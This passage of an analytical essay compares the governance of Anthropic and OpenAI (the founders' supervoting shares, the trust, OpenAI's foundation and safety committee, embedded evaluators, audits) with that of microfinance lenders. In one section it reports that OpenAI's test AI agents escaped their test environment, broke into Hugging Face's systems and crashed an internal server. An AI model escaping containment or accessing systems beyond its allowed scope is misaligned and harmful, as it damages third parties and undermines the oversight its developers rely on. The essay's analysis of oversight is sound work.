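| T, the trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F, the founders' company | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| A, the public and other shareholders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E, employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N, mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

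The founders can give away nearly all their ordinary shares without losing control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which implies that the seven together own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. They would then own about 2 percent of the company but still have 50.1 percent of the vote. Each would also keep stock worth about $4 billion at the sale price, and therefore a large financial interest in the company's success.

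If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Their control ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. With three left, two of them could decide most shareholder votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says the arrangement is meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. It protects the mission from investors only if the founders stay committed to that mission.

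The trust is supposed to be independent of both groups. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's arrangements insulate its trustees from any financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

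The trustees cannot stop a product themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they must work mainly through the directors they choose. It is also unclear whether those directors would decide whether to release a dangerous product. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the prospectus did not seem to require managers to defer to the board on such a decision.

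The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026. The trust had therefore chosen three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive could break a tie under the rules at the time.

The trust's power has no end date, but others can change it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees agree. The trust agreement is not public, so the exact conditions are hard for outsiders to check. Requiring employees' agreement is a real obstacle to overruling the trust if they joined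 for the mission, but employees who own shares also gain when the price rises.

Published accounts describe directors the trust has appointed, such as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. They don't describe any profitable decision that the trust or its directors rejected.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 they allowed the business to become a public benefit corporation on condition that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

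Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create other shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk limits would allow.

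These powers come from special shares, separate from the foundation's 26 percent stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. But it could also give up the special shares, and it would then lose most of its powers.

The agreement should be easier to enforce than the social terms of the Ben & Jerry's contract. California's attorney general can take a dispute to court and is entitled to 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission. The memorandum does not give the attorney general an explicit veto, but the notice period allows the attorney general time to object.

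OpenAI's committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, calls this encouraging. Kolter's testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays.

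It is less clear how much the committee sees. The agreement entitles the committee's chair to attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as the directors. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed the fault and resumed similar tests three days later.

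The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. IFC's ombudsman found a similar gap in IFC's supervision of Cambodian lenders.

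In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The appointment met the attorneys general's requirement for a second foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The other nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which was also written by critics. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

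The foundation also has a financial reason not to block profitable decisions. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost it about $2 billion. In March, the foundation said it would spend at least half that amount over the following year. The social owners of Compartamos were in a similar position.

OpenAI's history also shows that people without a vote can reverse a board's most important decision, even when the board has the legal power to make it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. As Stokel-Walker recounts, employees revolted, investors applied pressure and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors responsible left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode did not test whether the board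 would refuse profit.

### Changes to missions and policies

OpenAI's restructuring also removed a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that giving the business the same mission as the foundation "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together." This resembles the "win-win" view of microfinance in the 1990s. OpenAI's claim may often be true, since customers may leave a company whose models harm them. But the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety would be unnecessary if the mission and commercial success never conflicted.

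Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The mission's wording has not changed since then, but the group says the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, which is different from ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

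OpenAI's safety policies have changed more. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, says the company will stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain says the newer document leaves out the commitment to stop, mostly covers models OpenAI has released, and says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

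The older framework remains in effect, and OpenAI plausibly wrote the newer one to comply with the law. But California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it. Promising less for that reason would be a response to legal risk, and there is no evidence that pressure for revenue caused the change.

OpenAI has also delayed some of its work for safety. When its Astra model approached the critical level for hacking, the company paused some training and testing. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it said it would slow training while it adopted new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

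Anthropic's filing sets a different limit on what the company will do for its mission. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it will slow development of its most advanced AI only if the whole industry does the same. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead may see little benefit in slowing down alone, even if nobody on its board cares about profit.

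### Assessors and auditors

Outside evaluators can look for problems that directors may not hear about. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

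OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The scope may matter as much as the redactions, because an assessor who studies a model's behavior may never see how managers decided to train it.

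Evaluators can publish what they find, but none of these agreements is known to let them stop a release, so they depend on a board, a regulator or the public to act on their reports. The independent analysts who warned about microfinance in India and Cambodia had the same difficulty, and had much less inside information.

Governments are also starting to require or encourage audits. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Because the companies hire their own auditors, much as lenders usually commission their own social ratings, an auditor that wants to keep the work has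 a reason to be lenient.

A 2026 Illinois law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies cannot legally drop these audits when they become inconvenient, but how much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditor can inspect and whether anyone outside the company can read the results.

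### Whether these checks are stronger than a lender's

On paper, the AI companies have better protection than Compartamos did. Compartamos had no separate body to challenge its social owners if they chose high profits. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, and OpenAI's committee has an explicit duty to put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. A committee or an embedded assessor can also object before the company releases a model, whereas the ombudsman in Cambodia reported too late to prevent most of the harm.

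Legal experts are interested but cautious. Frazier called Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of the trustees. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the law requires these companies to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well they are governed. She said of the directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

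The two delays at OpenAI are useful evidence, but they may have cost the company little. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a month and expects a new model to raise that by a tenth. Delaying the model for a month costs $500 million in revenue, while refusing to release it for a year costs $6 billion. A committee that could impose the month's delay might face much more resistance if it tried to block the release for a year, including from employees and investors like those who brought Altman back.

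More disclosure would make the committee's record easier to judge. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to report publicly on progress toward its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for these reports to include when the committee delayed or halted a model, how it learned of safety incidents and what staff it had for investigating them.
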